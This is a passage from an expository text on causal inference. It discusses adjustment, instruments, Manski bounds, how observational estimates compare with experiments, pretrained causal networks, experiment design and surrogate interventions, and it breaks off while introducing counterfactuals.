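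The name "back-door" comes from the causal graph. An arrow from treatment to recovery represents the effect, but a second path runs backwards from treatment to severity and then forwards to recovery, creating the misleading association. Under Pearl's back-door criterion, a set of recorded variables is enough if it blocks every path from treatment to recovery that begins with an arrow into treatment, and contains nothing that the treatment affects. This is often easier to meet than the lemma's condition. If the pharmacy sometimes runs out of the drug, its stock is a direct cause of treatment, but an analyst can leave it out if it is connected with recovery only through treatment.

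The model must also leave out variables that the treatment affects. If the treatment works by bringing down a fever, comparing treated and untreated patients with the same temperature the next day will hide much of the benefit. Adding every available column to a model can therefore ruin an estimate of an effect, even though it is good practice for many prediction tasks.

Lattimore and Ong apply the adjustment formula to a plan for universal preschool, with family background as the confounder. They also quantify what the causal graph adds. With three yes-or-no variables (family background, preschool and graduation), seven numbers describe everything in the records. Predicting the result of every intervention on one or two of the variables requires thirty more, and with the graph we can calculate all thirty from the original seven.

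Real records may have hundreds of columns, and few patients will match on all of them. Analysts therefore often train an ordinary predictive model of the outcome, using the treatment and the other columns as inputs. They then compute two predictions per patient, one with the treatment column set to "yes" and one with it set to "no", and average the differences across patients. Nothing in the training is causal, but the model is an effect predictor for that treatment if the other columns satisfy the back-door criterion and the model is accurate.

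### Natural experiments

Even when the records omit the confounder, here how ill each patient was, an analyst can sometimes estimate a treatment's effect if something close to random influenced who got it. Suppose the hospital's treatment room closes for repairs on days that have nothing to do with who falls ill. On ordinary days, the doctors treat 50 per cent of patients, and 64 per cent of all patients recover. On repair days, they treat 30 per cent, and 61 per cent of all patients recover. For every 100 patients, the repairs prevent 20 from being treated, and 3 fewer recover. Treatment would therefore have raised the recovery rate among the patients who missed it because of the repairs by 3/20, or 15 percentage points.

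Researchers call an event like the closure a natural experiment, and the variable that records it an instrument. The calculation is valid only if the repairs affect recovery solely through the treatment, which would be false if they also closed the intensive care ward. It also assumes that nobody gets the treatment because of the repairs. Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026) note in *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* that this ratio generally gives a "local" effect, which here means the effect on patients whose treatment depended on the room. The answer is 15 points because the repairs affect severe and mild cases equally. If the doctors had turned away only mild cases, they would have treated 40 per cent of patients, 63 per cent of all patients would have recovered, and the ratio would have been 10 points, the effect on mild cases.

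### What remains without the assumption

Once the records include severity, the analyst only has to assume that doctors' choice of whom to treat is as good as random among patients with the same recorded severity. This may still be false, because doctors may prefer to treat patients who have family at home to look after them, and those patients may recover better even without treatment. The problem of the two hospitals with identical records could then recur among the severe patients. Recording more variables may remove some of the confounding, but the analyst can't confirm from the records that none is left.

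Analysts can sometimes detect a hidden confounder by testing an outcome that the treatment could not have affected, called a negative control. If this week's treatment appears to have improved last year's health even after adjustment, the two groups must differ in some way that the adjustment missed. Finding no such effect is less informative, because a confounder might affect recovery this week without having affected health last year.

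The records also put bounds on the treatment's effect without any assumption about how the doctors choose. In the records without severity, half of the patients got the treatment. Those who got it and recovered make up 29 per cent of all patients, and those who recovered without it make up 35 per cent. If the hospital had treated everyone, the first 29 per cent would still have recovered. The number of recoveries in the untreated half could have been anywhere from none to all, so the overall recovery rate lies between 29 and 79 per cent. By the same reasoning, the rate if nobody got the treatment lies between 35 and 85 per cent. The effect is therefore between 29 − 85 = −56 and 79 − 35 = +44 percentage points.

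These are known as Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski. For a yes-or-no outcome and two actions, they are always 100 points apart, half the full range of −100 to +100, and they always include zero. Data from more patients would not narrow them, because the uncertainty is about outcomes that nobody observed. The effects that fit these records in the earlier examples (+15, −12 and zero) all lie within the bounds.

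Modest assumptions can narrow the range. For example, the doctors may confirm that they tend to treat patients with worse prospects. Then the untreated patients would have done at least as well on the treatment as the treated patients did, so at least 58 per cent of all patients would recover if everyone got it. The treated patients would have done no better without it than the untreated patients did, so at most 70 per cent would recover if nobody got it. The effect now lies between minus 12 and plus 44 points, so the raw difference of minus 12, which looked like evidence of harm, is the worst case.

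### How observational estimates compare with experiments

Researchers can check whether an adjustment has worked by comparing the result with that of a randomised experiment on the same question. In the RCT-DUPLICATE programme, Wang, Schneeweiss and colleagues tried to reproduce 32 drug trials using American insurance claims, and they reported the results in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (2023). For each trial, they selected patients who would roughly have qualified for it and had just started one of the drugs being compared. They matched patients on their propensity scores and compared the groups' outcomes. They registered each protocol before analysing the outcomes, so they couldn't keep changing the method until its result matched the trial's.

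The correlation between the database results and the trial results was 0.82, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship. In about two thirds of the comparisons, the database estimate fell within the trial's 95 per cent confidence interval. Even if researchers repeated a trial at the same size, the second estimate would fall within the first one's interval only about 83 per cent of the time, because trials also have random error.

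The correlation was 0.93 in the 16 trials that the researchers could imitate closely and 0.53 in the other 16. Claims data often can't reproduce a trial that started treatment in hospital, for instance, or one that took patients off their existing drugs on entry. In such cases the database study may have correctly answered a slightly different question, so a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean that the study was confounded. The researchers divided the trials only after the main analysis, which makes the 0.93 less secure than the overall correlation of 0.82.

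The results in advertising are much worse. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2019) examines 15 experiments on Facebook with 500 million observations of users. In each experiment, Facebook randomly withheld a campaign's ads from some users. The researchers used this control group to measure the true effect, then ignored the control group and compared users who had seen the ads with similar users who could have seen them but hadn't. In half of the experiments, the estimated increase in purchases was wrong by a factor of three with every observational method. Most of the errors were overestimates.

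Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023) repeated the exercise in *Close Enough?* with 663 experiments and more than 5,000 facts about each user. They tried two methods, propensity matching and double machine learning, which uses flexible models to predict both who sees the ad and who responds. The table gives the median estimate from each approach of the percentage increase due to the ads.

| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity matching |
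|---|---|---|---|
| Early step, such as visiting a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Intermediate step | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late step, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The gap between the two fields comes partly from who was compared. Most of the medical studies compared people starting one drug with people starting another for the same condition, so all the patients had seen a doctor and needed treatment. The advertising studies compared people who saw an ad with people who didn't. A user has to be on Facebook to see an ad there, and people who spend more time online may also buy more online. Facebook also aims ads at users who are likely to respond, so it selects people partly on the outcome the researchers want to measure. Even 5,000 recorded facts may not capture everything that affects who sees an ad.

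Advertising effects are also small compared with the differences between people. Suppose an ad raises purchases by 5 per cent, but even after every adjustment, the people who saw it would have been 18 per cent more likely to buy without it. The estimated increase will be 24 per cent (1.05 × 1.18 = 1.24), nearly five times the true one. The same bias would turn a true increase of 29 per cent into an estimate of 52 per cent, less than double. This may help explain why the relative errors in the table are largest for purchases, at least with double machine learning.

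The medical results show that observational data can come close to a randomised trial when the groups start out similar and the records cover the right things. But the researchers chose 32 trials they thought they had some chance of imitating, so the results may not carry over to drugs or questions for which claims data are a poor fit. The advertising results show that having a very large number of users and recorded facts is no substitute for knowing how users are selected to see an ad.

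### Predictors trained on simulated worlds

Since 2025, several groups have trained neural networks to estimate effects directly from observational tables. These networks build on TabPFN, which takes in a whole table and predicts the missing entry in a new row without further training. TabPFN learned to do this from millions of artificial tables. The newer networks work the same way, but they are trained to predict the result of an action.

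*Do-PFN* (Robertson, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) trains a network on data generated from random structural causal models. The computer first runs each causal model without intervening, which produces an observational table of treatments, outcomes and other variables. It then sets the treatment from outside in the same causal model and records the outcome. The network learns to predict this interventional outcome from the observational table, the details of a new case and the treatment set for that case, with log loss as the penalty, as in the hospital example. After training on millions of these causal models, the network makes the same kind of prediction from a real observational table. It has 7.3 million parameters, which is very small by current standards, and trained in 48 hours on one graphics card.

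Robertson and colleagues trained a second network, Dont-PFN, on the same artificial worlds, but with observational outcomes as the target. Across six kinds of causal graph, Do-PFN predicted the results of interventions significantly better than Dont-PFN. This supports the claim that training data can make a predictor causal, since the main difference between the two networks was whether the target came from an intervention. Do-PFN also did about as well as methods that were given the true causal graph. However, nearly all of these tests used artificial data. For the two real tables, from online sales and law school admissions, the "true" effects came from a model based on a widely accepted causal graph.

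Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues (2025), in *CausalPFN*, make the stronger assumption that there are no hidden confounders. Their simulator takes a real or artificial table, keeps some columns as case details, and relabels two others as the average outcomes with and without treatment. A random formula then turns the case details into a probability of treatment, and each case is treated with that probability. The network receives the details, the treatment and one outcome for each case, and must predict the true average outcome under either treatment for a new case. Because treatment depends only on columns the network receives, none of its training worlds has a hidden confounder. Their presentation slides give the example of an online shop that has records of which customers got a 10 per cent discount and what they bought, and must decide whether to offer one to a student looking at a Bluetooth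 speaker.

Balazadeh and colleagues tested the network on 310 datasets from four standard benchmarks. The table gives the typical error in the predicted effect for an individual case. The errors for Lalonde, which concerns job training and earnings, are in thousands of dollars.

| | IHDP | ACIC 2016 | Lalonde CPS | Lalonde PSID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 0.58 | 0.92 | 8.96 | 14.40 |
| TabPFN, without causal training | 0.95 | 0.54 | 9.45 | 18.70 |
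| Best conventional method on each benchmark | 1.73 | 0.60 | 9.22 | 14.55 |

CausalPFN had the best average rank for individual effects, at 2.3 compared with 3.6 for the next method, although two simpler methods ranked slightly higher for average effects. It is also fast, taking about 0.03 seconds for an IHDP dataset according to *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks*, a 2026 paper that introduces a successor trained on both kinds of outcome together.

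Nobody trained TabPFN to predict the results of interventions, yet it beat every conventional method in the table on the first two benchmarks and beat CausalPFN on one of them. The lemma explains why. IHDP began as a randomised trial of home visits and other support for premature infants, but *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) points out that its outcomes are simulated from the recorded variables alone. This rules out hidden confounding, so a good prediction of the outcome under each treatment is also a good prediction of the effect. Further causal training on Balazadeh and colleagues' own simulator still reduced TabPFN's errors on all four benchmarks.

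The economist Robert LaLonde published the Lalonde data in 1986 to test whether observational methods could recover the result of a real job-training experiment, and many of them failed. *Data-informed Adaptation of Foundation Models for Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) describes the current benchmark, which combines the trained workers with a comparison group from a general survey, then fits a generative model to produce outcomes with known effects. That model assumes that the recorded variables account for all the confounding, so the benchmark no longer tests whether observational methods can recover an experimental result when that assumption may be false.

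Balazadeh and colleagues also used data from five real marketing experiments, where CausalPFN was slightly better on average than the alternatives at identifying the customers a campaign would influence most. But a company had assigned those campaigns at random, so there was no hidden confounding there either. These results are good evidence that the network can estimate effects when the table contains the necessary information, but they provide little evidence of how it would do on Facebook's records.

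Because the two hospitals have identical records, a network's estimate of the treatment effect depends on which kinds of hospital its simulator produces and how often. If a network like Do-PFN were trained in a simulator that produces only these two kinds, the first three times as often as the second, its best prediction for recovery would be 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.58 = 67 per cent with treatment and 0.75 × 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.70 = 59 per cent without. The estimated effect is about 8 points, which is wrong in both hospitals and depends entirely on the three-to-one ratio. A network like CausalPFN is trained without any hospitals of the first kind, so its estimate would approach minus 12 points. A larger table would reduce the uncertainty it reports around that estimate, even for a hospital of the first kind, where the treatment helps.

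Both groups recognise this dependence. Robertson and colleagues say that their theoretical guarantee is an average over the simulated worlds and doesn't mean that the network can estimate every effect. Balazadeh and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the ideal estimates for their method approach the truth as the table grows if and only if worlds with the same observational data also have the same effects. They also found that a network trained on one family of functions and tested on another was severely overconfident, though a correction based on the observational data removed the overconfidence in their tests. An analyst using the older methods has to state the assumption that no confounder is missing, whereas with a pretrained network, whoever wrote the simulator has already decided whether to assume this, and a user may never look at that decision.

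Jung and colleagues tested how much the available information matters by generating 40 artificial worlds and giving the networks four versions of each, which differed only in their visible columns. One version included the confounder, another an instrument, a third the intermediate step through which the treatment worked, and a fourth two noisy measurements of the confounder. No pretrained effect estimator did best in all four. CausalFM, a 2026 network whose simulator covers several of these situations, was best with the instrument. In the other three versions, combining a newer TabPFN with an explicit formula, such as an adjustment for the confounder, gave the lowest errors. The comparison somewhat disadvantages Do-PFN and CausalPFN, which received the instrument and the noisy measurements as ordinary columns, without any indication of their roles.

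They also changed the worlds themselves. When they reversed the confounder's influence but left the effect alone, CausalPFN's estimates changed, although they should have stayed the same. Do-PFN's estimates did not increase enough when the effect was doubled. Hiding the confounder sharply increased the errors of most models. In a separate test with yes-or-no variables, the task was to estimate the range of effects that the data allowed, including the Manski bounds, and methods built on TabPFN came closest to the correct limits.

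## What a model learns from interventions, and what it does not

An analyst who has only the first hospital's records must assume something about how its doctors choose which patients to treat. The hospital can avoid that assumption by tossing a fair coin for each of its next 1,000 patients and treating only those who get heads. Suppose it does this, still without recording how ill anyone is, and trains the same simple predictor on the results.

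### Why a coin toss removes confounding

The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested the idea in the 1930s. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) summarise his reasoning in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*. If the treatment comes from a known probability distribution that is independent of every other variable, no other cause can influence the treatment, so there can be no confounding.

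In the first hospital, the probability of any combination of severity, treatment and recovery is a product of three rules:

P(severity) × P(treatment | severity) × P(recovery | severity, treatment)

The coin replaces the middle rule with 1/2 for every patient and leaves the other two unchanged. On the causal graph, this erases the arrow from severity to treatment. Such a trial would give the following average results.

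| | Treated | of whom recover | Untreated | of whom recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 250 | 125 | 250 | 75 |
| Mild | 250 | 225 | 250 | 200 |
| All | 500 | 350 (70%) | 500 | 275 (55%) |

The hospital again sees only the bottom row, but this time the row shows the correct effect of treatment. Severe cases make up half of each group, just as they would if the hospital treated everyone or no one. P(severe | treated) now equals P(severe), so P(recover | treated) equals P(recover | do(treat)).

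The predictor and its loss are the same as before. For treated patients, the average log loss is now −0.70 ln q − 0.30 ln(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.70. A model that kept the old figure of 0.58 would have a loss of 0.642, compared with the minimum of 0.611. Training on the coin's records therefore moves the model towards the causal answers, whereas the same training on the doctors' records moved it away. The finished model has no variable for severity, no graph and no concept of an intervention, but it is still an effect predictor for treating and not treating, so it counts as causal by the least demanding of the three standards.

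Anyone who uses a predictor's output for a decision has to know how the data arose, and that information isn't in the model. The figures of 58 and 70 per cent were true effects in the second hospital, where doctors always tossed a coin, but misleading in the first, even though the two hospitals' records matched. A sceptic may therefore say that the causal knowledge is in the head of whoever tossed the coin, and this is partly right. But knowing how somebody ran a trial takes no theory of the disease.

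The coin works because its result doesn't depend on the patient's condition. Randomness alone would not be enough. A lottery that gave severe patients an 80 per cent chance of treatment and mild patients a 20 per cent chance would be random, but it would reproduce the doctors' misleading figures. Treating one patient in ten at random, whatever their condition, would give the right figures, though the hospital would need more patients to measure the recovery rate of the treated precisely.

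Randomisation also balances the groups only on average. In a single trial of 1,000 patients, one group may get more of the severe cases by chance, and the estimated effect is typically about 3 points away from the true 15. Unlike the error from confounding, this error shrinks as the trial grows, and would be about 0.3 points with 100,000 patients.

### Mixed records, with and without labels

Few hospitals would let a coin decide every case. Suppose half of the rows in the database come from the trial and half from the doctors' ordinary practice, and nobody has noted which are which. The coin and the doctors each treat half of their patients, so trial patients make up half of the treated rows and half of the untreated ones. The predictor converges on the averages:

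P(recover | treated) = (0.58 + 0.70)/2 = 0.64

P(recover | untreated) = (0.70 + 0.55)/2 = 0.625

The estimated effect is 1.5 points instead of 15. In the combined data, severe patients have a 65 per cent chance of treatment and mild patients a 35 per cent chance, so the coin has weakened the influence of severity on treatment but has not removed it. The table gives the results for other mixtures.

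| Share of rows randomised | Treated who recover | Untreated who recover | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58% | 70% | −12 points |
| 25% | 61% | 66.25% | −5.25 |
| 50% | 64% | 62.5% | +1.5 |
| 75% | 67% | 58.75% | +8.25 |
| 100% | 70% | 55% | +15 |

If r is the randomised share of the data, the estimate is −12 + 27r points, so the treatment looks harmful whenever r is below 12/27, or about 44 per cent.

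Even a more capable model could not separate the trial rows from the others by itself, because a treated patient who recovered has the same entries whether the treatment took place in the trial or under the doctors' care. Eberhardt and colleagues point out more generally that a sample drawn from several causal systems is equivalent to a sample with an unrecorded variable that identifies which system each case came from.

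Recording that variable solves the problem. If the data include a column showing whether the coin or a doctor decided each patient's treatment, the predictor can learn four recovery rates. When the coin decided, 70 per cent of treated patients and 55 per cent of untreated patients recovered. When a doctor decided, the rates were 58 and 70 per cent. Training favours using the column, but only weakly. For treated patients, it reduces the average loss only from 0.653 to 0.646, so a model with little training data or a strong bias towards simple solutions might not learn to use it.

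The extra column serves as the regime indicator in Dawid's framework. Dawid gives the indicator no probability distribution because it marks which of his three regimes applies, not something that happens to the patient. Whoever uses the trained model also has to set the column. An administrator deciding whether to treat everyone needs the prediction for a patient whose treatment was decided by a coin flip, while an insurer forecasting next year's recoveries under current practice needs the prediction for a patient whose treatment was decided by a doctor. If the administrator left the column set to "doctor", the model would give the same misleading answer as before, even though it could give the right one.

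Labelled rows also let an analyst test for confounding, which neither kind of record allows alone. If the doctors' choices were not confounded, the recovery rate for a given treatment would be the same however patients came to receive it, and the label would not change the predictions. Dawid regards such a stable rate as a modular component that an analyst can carry from one regime to another. In this hospital, the rates differ between the two kinds of record by 12 points for treated patients and 15 for untreated ones, so the doctors must have been responding to something the records left out.

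### Choosing which experiments to run

The choice of what to randomise limits what a model can learn. With a single treatment the choice is obvious, but a biologist studying twenty genes that may switch one another on and off has to decide which ones to manipulate. *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions* (Verma and Srivastava, 2021) gives the example of a delivery robot that has only ever encountered blue crates. A learner that only watches the robot might conclude that it can deliver only blue crates. Handing the robot a red crate would settle the question. Verma and Srivastava's assessment program similarly has a robot carry out chosen sequences of actions in a simulator.

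Eberhardt and colleagues asked how many experiments are enough to find every causal arrow among N variables. Randomising a variable shows which others it influences but hides what normally influences it, because random assignment replaces its usual causes. In the hospital trial, severity and treatment are unrelated, so even an analyst who had data on severity could not learn from the trial that doctors used to give the treatment to the sicker patients.

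Each pair of variables therefore needs two tests. If an experimenter randomises A and finds no direct link with B, either B causes A or neither directly causes the other. To find out which, the experimenter can randomise B instead, or leave both alone and check whether they are associated after accounting for the other variables. The experimenter can't learn anything about the link between them by randomising both in the same experiment.

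Identifying the causal relations among N variables takes N − 1 experiments in the worst case if the experimenter randomises one variable at a time. If the experimenter can randomise any number of variables at once, independently of each other, it takes log₂(N) + 1, with the logarithm rounded down. For eight variables, that is four experiments instead of seven, and for a thousand variables, ten instead of 999.

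With eight variables, the experimenter can do this by giving each one a different three-digit binary code, from 000 to 111. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, and the second and third experiments use the second and third digits in the same way. Any two codes differ in at least one digit, so for every pair of variables, some experiment randomises one and not the other. The only difficulty is that all three experiments randomise variable 111, which hides its causes. A fourth round without interventions reveals them.

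Most laboratories can randomise several variables together, but only up to some limit. Eberhardt and colleagues also give a formula for the number of experiments in this case. For 64 variables, with at most eight randomised at a time, it gives 19 experiments, compared with 63 when only one can be randomised at a time and seven when there is no limit.

These results assume no unrecorded common causes, no feedback loops and no bias in which cases enter the sample. They also assume that the experimenter knows exactly which variables are associated in each experiment, as if every experiment had unlimited data. For this reason, Eberhardt and colleagues call their figures the lowest of worst-case bounds. For systems with unrecorded common causes, they only conjecture that N single-variable experiments, or 2 log₂(N) experiments on many variables at once, are always enough.

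Choosing each experiment based on earlier results cannot reduce the number of single-variable experiments needed in the worst case, but it can save a lot of work in typical cases. *Two Optimal Strategies for Active Learning of Causal Models from Interventional Data* (Hauser and Bühlmann, 2012) describes one strategy that picks the single variable whose randomisation would settle the direction of the most arrows, and another that minimises the total number of experiments when each can involve many variables.

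Scherrer, Bilaniuk and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Neural Causal Models with Active Interventions*, applied the idea to neural networks. Their learner keeps a probability for each possible arrow and uses these to draw a set of plausible graphs. It then simulates every available intervention in every one of those graphs and gives each intervention a score:

D = variance between graphs / variance within graphs

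The numerator is large when the graphs predict different outcomes for the intervention. Dividing by the variation within each graph's predictions keeps noise alone from producing a high score. Suppose the learner's data don't show whether a falling barometer needle causes storms or only accompanies them. For an intervention that pushes the needle down, a graph with an arrow from needle to storm predicts bad weather, and a graph without that arrow predicts no change. This intervention would get a high score, so the learner would select it next.

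Scherrer and colleagues tested this on artificial systems of 15 variables and counted the arrows that the network missed, added or reversed. On the densest random graphs, the network averaged 7.2 errors with randomly chosen interventions and none with targeted ones. In a system where every pair of variables had an arrow, targeting reduced the errors from 24 to 7. An older method that also used interventional data made 39.3 errors on the densest random graphs, about the same as a related method that used only observations, so interventional data did not guarantee success.

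The learner mostly chose to intervene on variables with many downstream effects, and almost never on variables with none. This makes sense, because randomising a variable that affects nothing yields only more observations of the others. On two standard benchmarks, a protein-signalling dataset and a small medical network, choosing interventions this way required fewer samples but didn't make the final graph more accurate. The protein result is hard to interpret because researchers disagree about whether the accepted graph is correct.

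### Actions nobody has tried

A trial of one treatment does not measure the effects of another. Pearl (2019) applies this point to reinforcement learning in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*. He says reinforcement learning can infer the consequences of the interventions it made in training "but ONLY those interventions", and argues that a learner needs a causal model to predict the effect of an untried action.

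*Causal Inference by Surrogate Experiments* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2012) shows how such a model helps. Researchers want to know how cholesterol affects heart disease. They cannot set a person's cholesterol directly, but they can randomise diet. Suppose they assign 1,000 people to each of two diets (the figures are invented).

| | Low cholesterol | of whom ill | High cholesterol | of whom ill | Ill in total |
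|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diet A | 600 | 60 | 400 | 80 | 140 (14%) |
| Diet B | 300 | 30 | 700 | 140 | 170 (17%) |

A table of effects for these diets contains two numbers, 14 and 17 per cent. It gives no prediction for a new drug that lowers everyone's cholesterol. But suppose the researchers also know that diet affects the heart only through cholesterol, and that no hidden factor influences both cholesterol and heart disease directly. Hidden factors may still influence people's usual diet along with either of the other two, because randomising the diet removes their effect on it. Bareinboim and Pearl's formula then gives the effect of setting cholesterol:

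P(ill | do(low)) = P(ill and low | do(diet A)) / P(low | do(diet A)) = 0.06/0.60 = 0.10

The same calculation gives 20 per cent for high cholesterol, so the drug should reduce heart disease to 10 per cent if it has no other effect on the heart. If the assumptions are right, diet B must lead to the same two figures, and it does. This match doesn't prove the assumptions, though a mismatch would have refuted them.

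The researchers can also predict how a new diet will affect heart disease. If a short study finds that diet C gives 90 per cent of people low cholesterol, then 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 11 per cent should develop heart disease, and the researchers don't have to wait years to make that prediction. This works because they can change each part of the model separately. Diet C replaces the part that links diet to cholesterol and leaves the link from cholesterol to heart disease unchanged. A plain table of effects has no such parts, so a new diet would require a new row and a trial to fill it.

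An ordinary predictor trained on the trial, with cholesterol as an input, would already give the figures of 10 and 20 per cent as forecasts for people who turn out to have low or high cholesterol. The causal graph adds a reason to read these forecasts as effects of cholesterol. That reason disappears if, for example, people who exercise have both lower cholesterol and healthier hearts. Some of the difference between 10 and 20 per cent would then be due to exercise, and randomising diet would not remove that part. Pearl points out that no algorithm can then recover the effect of cholesterol from diet experiments, and that a learner without a causal model cannot tell whether it faces such a case.

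Bareinboim and Pearl prove exactly when surrogate experiments of this kind can identify an effect that observations alone cannot. Every causal path from the surrogate (diet) to the outcome must pass through the variable of interest (cholesterol), and the effect of that variable must be identifiable once the arrows into the surrogate are removed from the causal graph. Economists use a similar approach called "encouragement design". In an example from *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019), experimenters could not directly set how much people knew about retirement plans, so they used financial rewards to change it.

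Familiar actions can also be combined in untried ways. A laboratory that can switch off any of 20 genes has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations and can test only a few. The simplest way to predict the untested results is to add up the effects of switching off each gene separately. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning*, a 2024 set of lecture notes, gives seasoning as an example.

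A cook who has tried salt and pepper separately can predict the result of using both if they improve the dish independently and their effects add up. *Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models* (2025) makes a similar assumption to predict the joint effect of several actions from observational data and experiments on one action at a time.

The assumption that the effects of separate interventions add up is often false. Suppose 40 per cent of patients recover untreated, 55 per cent with drug A and 60 per cent with drug B. If the effects add, 75 per cent will recover with both. If the drugs work in the same way, the figure may be no higher than 60, and if they react badly together, it may be lower than 40. Separate trials of the two drugs are consistent with all three possibilities.

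Bravo-Hermsdorff, Watson and colleagues (2023), in *Intervention Generalization*, object that an ordinary predictor fills such gaps by "leaps of faith", even when its builder presents them as a formal assumption such as linearity. They prefer to state which interventions can interact. In their example there are three on-off interventions, so eight combinations, and the laboratory has tried six. If interventions 1 and 3 each interact with 2 but not with each other, the six results determine the missing two. For a yes-or-no outcome such as whether a cell survives, the rule is simplest in terms of odds:

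odds(1, 2 and 3) = odds(1 and 2) × odds(2 and 3) / odds(2 alone)

Suppose the odds of survival are 1 to 1 with intervention 2 alone, 3 to 1 with interventions 1 and 2, and 2 to 1 with interventions 2 and 3. The predicted odds with all three are then 6 to 1, an 86 per cent chance of survival. If genes 1 and 3 are backups for each other, so that losing both is far worse than losing either, this prediction is too high. A laboratory can detect this by testing one of the missing combinations.

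Biologists have tested how well large models predict the effects of untried genetic interventions. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven deep-learning models with deliberately simple methods at predicting how cells respond to changes in one or two genes. Five of the seven were foundation models, large networks meant to learn general patterns from single-cell data. None of the seven beat the simple methods. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review of the field, reports that many other comparisons reached the same result, but that newer ones found measures on which the foundation models do better. The review concludes that the question is still unsettled.

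How well a model predicts the effects of a new intervention seems to depend on how much information it has about that intervention. *Generative Intervention Models for Causal Perturbation Modeling* (2024) presents a model that receives a description of each intervention along with its results. In simulations, it predicted the effects of completely new interventions well when the description carried enough information about what they did, and its accuracy fell as that information was reduced. It was also the most robust of the methods compared at predicting a drug's effect on cells at a dose missing from the training data. However, a new dose of a familiar drug differs much less from the training data than a drug with an unfamiliar mechanism would.

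### Interventions that miss their target or hit others

The hospital trial assigns patients to treatment by coin toss, but patients don't always take the treatment they are assigned. Suppose that 100 of the 250 severe patients assigned to treatment are too weak to swallow the tablets, and recover at the untreated rate of 30 per cent. Among the 500 patients assigned to treatment, 75 + 30 + 225 = 330 now recover, or 66 per cent. This is 11 percentage points more than in the untreated group. The difference correctly measures the effect of assigning the treatment under these conditions, but underestimates the effect of taking it.

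If an analyst tries to fix this by training the predictor on what patients actually took, the confounding returns, because the weakest patients have moved from the treated group to the untreated one. Of the 400 who took the tablets, 300 (75 per cent) recover, compared with 305 (51 per cent) of the 600 who did not. The apparent effect is 24 points, well above the true 15. The coin set only the assignment, so the data are interventional for the assignment and observational for the tablets.

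Other interventions change their target but also change other variables. Verma and Srivastava call these interventions "soft", and call an intervention "hard" if it sets the chosen variables and no others. Scherrer and colleagues instead use "soft" for an intervention that changes how a variable responds to its causes but leaves it dependent on them. A hospital guideline advising doctors to treat more of their mild cases would be soft in this second sense.

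A predictor trained on interventions can still be right when they have side effects, provided the same side effects occur where it is used. Suppose that being treated at all raises recovery by 5 points because it cheers patients up, and the tablets themselves add 15. A trial that compares treatment with no treatment will show a 20-point increase, and a predictor trained on it will be right for any hospital where treatment cheers patients up as much. It will be wrong for a hospital that gives patients the tablets without their knowledge. Pearl uses the same idea to detect side effects. If researchers know how much cholesterol affects life expectancy, and a diet improves life expectancy by more than its effect on cholesterol can explain, the rest of the benefit must come from something else the diet does.

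Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues treat an intervention purely as a label, so they don't have to say which variables it acts on. In their notation, 0 means leaving the system alone, and every other value stands for a definite procedure, which may change several variables at once or even set a variable at random 30 per cent of the time. A model trained with these labels can predict what each procedure does. But its predictions are about procedures rather than changes to particular variables, so a cleaner procedure that acts on only the intended gene counts as a new one.

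### Changed circumstances

Even a perfect trial measures effects only in the people who took part. In Dawid's headache example, data on other people's headaches can guide his decision about aspirin only if he considers his own headache similar to theirs, and he may not if it is unusually severe. He could then look only at headaches of similar severity, or build a statistical model of how severity matters and extrapolate from it. He might instead use the record of his own past headaches, which could give a different and arguably more relevant answer. Dawid therefore holds that there is no single objective probability to be found from the data.

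The hospital's trial has this problem if its results are used elsewhere. Suppose another hospital uses the predictor, but 80 per cent of its patients are severe cases. The predictor predicts that 70 per cent will recover with treatment and 55 per cent without. The true figures there are 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 58 per cent with treatment and 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 40 per cent without. Fewer patients recover than predicted, but the treatment raises the recovery rate by 18 points instead of 15. If the trial had recorded severity, the new hospital could have reweighted the results for its own patients, as in the back-door formula.

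With many characteristics instead of one, a trial may include too few patients of some kinds to support this. *Prediction-powered Generalization of Causal Inferences* (2024) proposes using observational data to help apply a trial's results to a population with different characteristics, and its methods worked in experiments on synthetic data. In cell biology, *VCBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict how cells respond to genetic and chemical changes, notes that the same change can have different effects in different types of cell. It therefore tests models on cell backgrounds they have not seen, as well as on new interventions and data from other studies.

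Acting on a prediction can also change the circumstances. A trial that vaccinates 1 per cent of a town reveals little about vaccinating everyone, because vaccinated people protect their neighbours. Dawid's main analysis excludes this case by assuming that each person's outcome depends only on that person's own treatment. This assumption is reasonable for aspirin but not for vaccines, so a predictor trained on the vaccine trial would be an effect predictor for vaccinating one more person, but not for a national programme.

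### Counterfactuals

Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of a driver who brakes hard. Enough test drives could show whether hard braking prevents accidents, but not whether it prevented one on a particular drive.

The drug trial with 50 per cent recovery in both groups has the same limitation. The table shows two populations that fit the trial's result, with patients sorted by what would happen to them with and without the drug.

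| Type of patient | If the drug affects nobody | If the drug saves half and harms half |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 50% | 0% |
| Recovers only with the drug | 0% | 50% |
| Recovers only without the drug | 0% | 50% |
| Never recovers | 50% | 0% |

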